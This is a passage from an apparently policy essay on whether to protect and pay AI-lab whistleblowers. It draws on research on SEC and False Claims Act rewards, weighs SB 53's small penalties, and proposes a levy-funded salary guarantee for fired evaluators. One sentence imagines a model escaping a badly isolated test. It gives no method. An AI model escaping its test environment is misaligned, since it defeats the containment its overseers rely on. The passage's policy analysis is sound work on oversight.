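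The increase came from press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower program and were covered by news outlets, and it faded after about six months. The paper is a preliminary draft, and it is easier to write a tip about an unguarded machine than about an AI test. Even so, an attorney general who wins a case against an AI developer would do well to publicize it widely, explain how to report a concern, and repeat the message twice a year.

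Financial security also encourages workers to report problems, even without a reward. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After the increases, workers filed more safety complaints and inspectors found more violations. The effect was concentrated at firms with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where workers had more reason to expect retaliation. This gives some support to the NRC's holding period and SB 53's temporary court orders, which can keep a worker's income coming in during a dispute. Unemployment benefits themselves would matter little to an evaluator who earns $400,000 a year.

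### Whether to pay AI whistleblowers

The SEC pays successful tipsters 10 to 30 percent of the penalty it collects. Nyreröd and Spagnolo note in *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* that the EU has chosen to protect whistleblowers without paying them. Beri and Baker want SEC-style rewards for AI whistleblowers, perhaps with a higher percentage because AI staff give up such lucrative careers by reporting.

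The evidence on fraud is encouraging. Dey and colleagues studied three appeals-court decisions that made False Claims Act rewards more generous in some parts of the country. Whistleblowers there filed 6.9 percent more lawsuits. The extra suits do not seem to have been frivolous, since the Justice Department spent longer investigating cases and a larger share ended in settlements. Whistleblowers' annual income fell by about $6,500 in the long run, but the average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for more than 20 years.

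Rewards may prevent fraud as well as expose it. Chicago Booth Review's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee of Baruch College, who estimated that exposure to state reward laws cut a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent. She measured fraud with statistical models that flag suspicious accounts, so her estimate depends on their accuracy. Audit firms also charged the affected companies about 5 percent less, possibly because they saw less risk.

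Critics worry that rewards attract false reports and encourage staff to bypass their managers. An earlier paper by Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) gave them some support, because only 30 percent of False Claims Act suits ended in a settlement and only half of the whistleblowers had reported internally first. But people were more likely to skip internal reporting at badly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate. In the later study, more generous rewards did not reduce internal reporting.

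Bad tips still take time to read. According to Beri and Baker, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people. Critics say the SEC's team of 30 to 50 people is far too small for the job. A new AI office would probably receive fewer tips, but each could take a specialist days to assess.

Payment might also weaken the moral motives that Beri and Baker found in nearly all their cases. Experiments on this have had mixed results, and Beri and Baker judge that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They warn that a very generous program could make companies more resistant to other safeguards, such as audits, and suggest introducing rewards gradually. They also suggest smaller rewards for people like auditors, who already have good reasons to look for wrongdoing. A developer might say the same of its evaluators, but evaluators' careers are more likely than auditors'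 to depend on the goodwill of the company they report.

The practical obstacle for AI is that rewards are a share of penalties, and the penalties are small. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum penalty is $300,000. An employee would be foolish to risk $2 million in unvested equity for that money, especially since a report that hurts the company could lower the value of any shares she keeps. If she had a 10 percent chance of success, the penalty would have to be about $67 million for a 30 percent share to be worth $2 million to her on average. Beri and Baker therefore want sanctions high enough to cancel what a company expects to gain by breaking the law, and rewards set as a share of those sanctions.

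Rewards are also a poor fit for the workplace duty. They pay for reports that lead to a penalty, usually after somebody has already broken a rule. The evaluator who only suspects that a test is badly isolated would earn nothing for saying so early. She might earn more by waiting until the model escaped and the penalty grew, though few people with her motives would do that.

Once penalties are large enough to share, Congress could give part of them to people who report violations that are later proven. In the meantime, it could protect the income of people who speak up before anything has gone wrong. Guaranteeing a year's salary to ten fired evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $4 million. A levy on developers could fund the guarantee, and an evaluator could draw on it while the dispute was still open, before anyone knew whether she had been right about the test.
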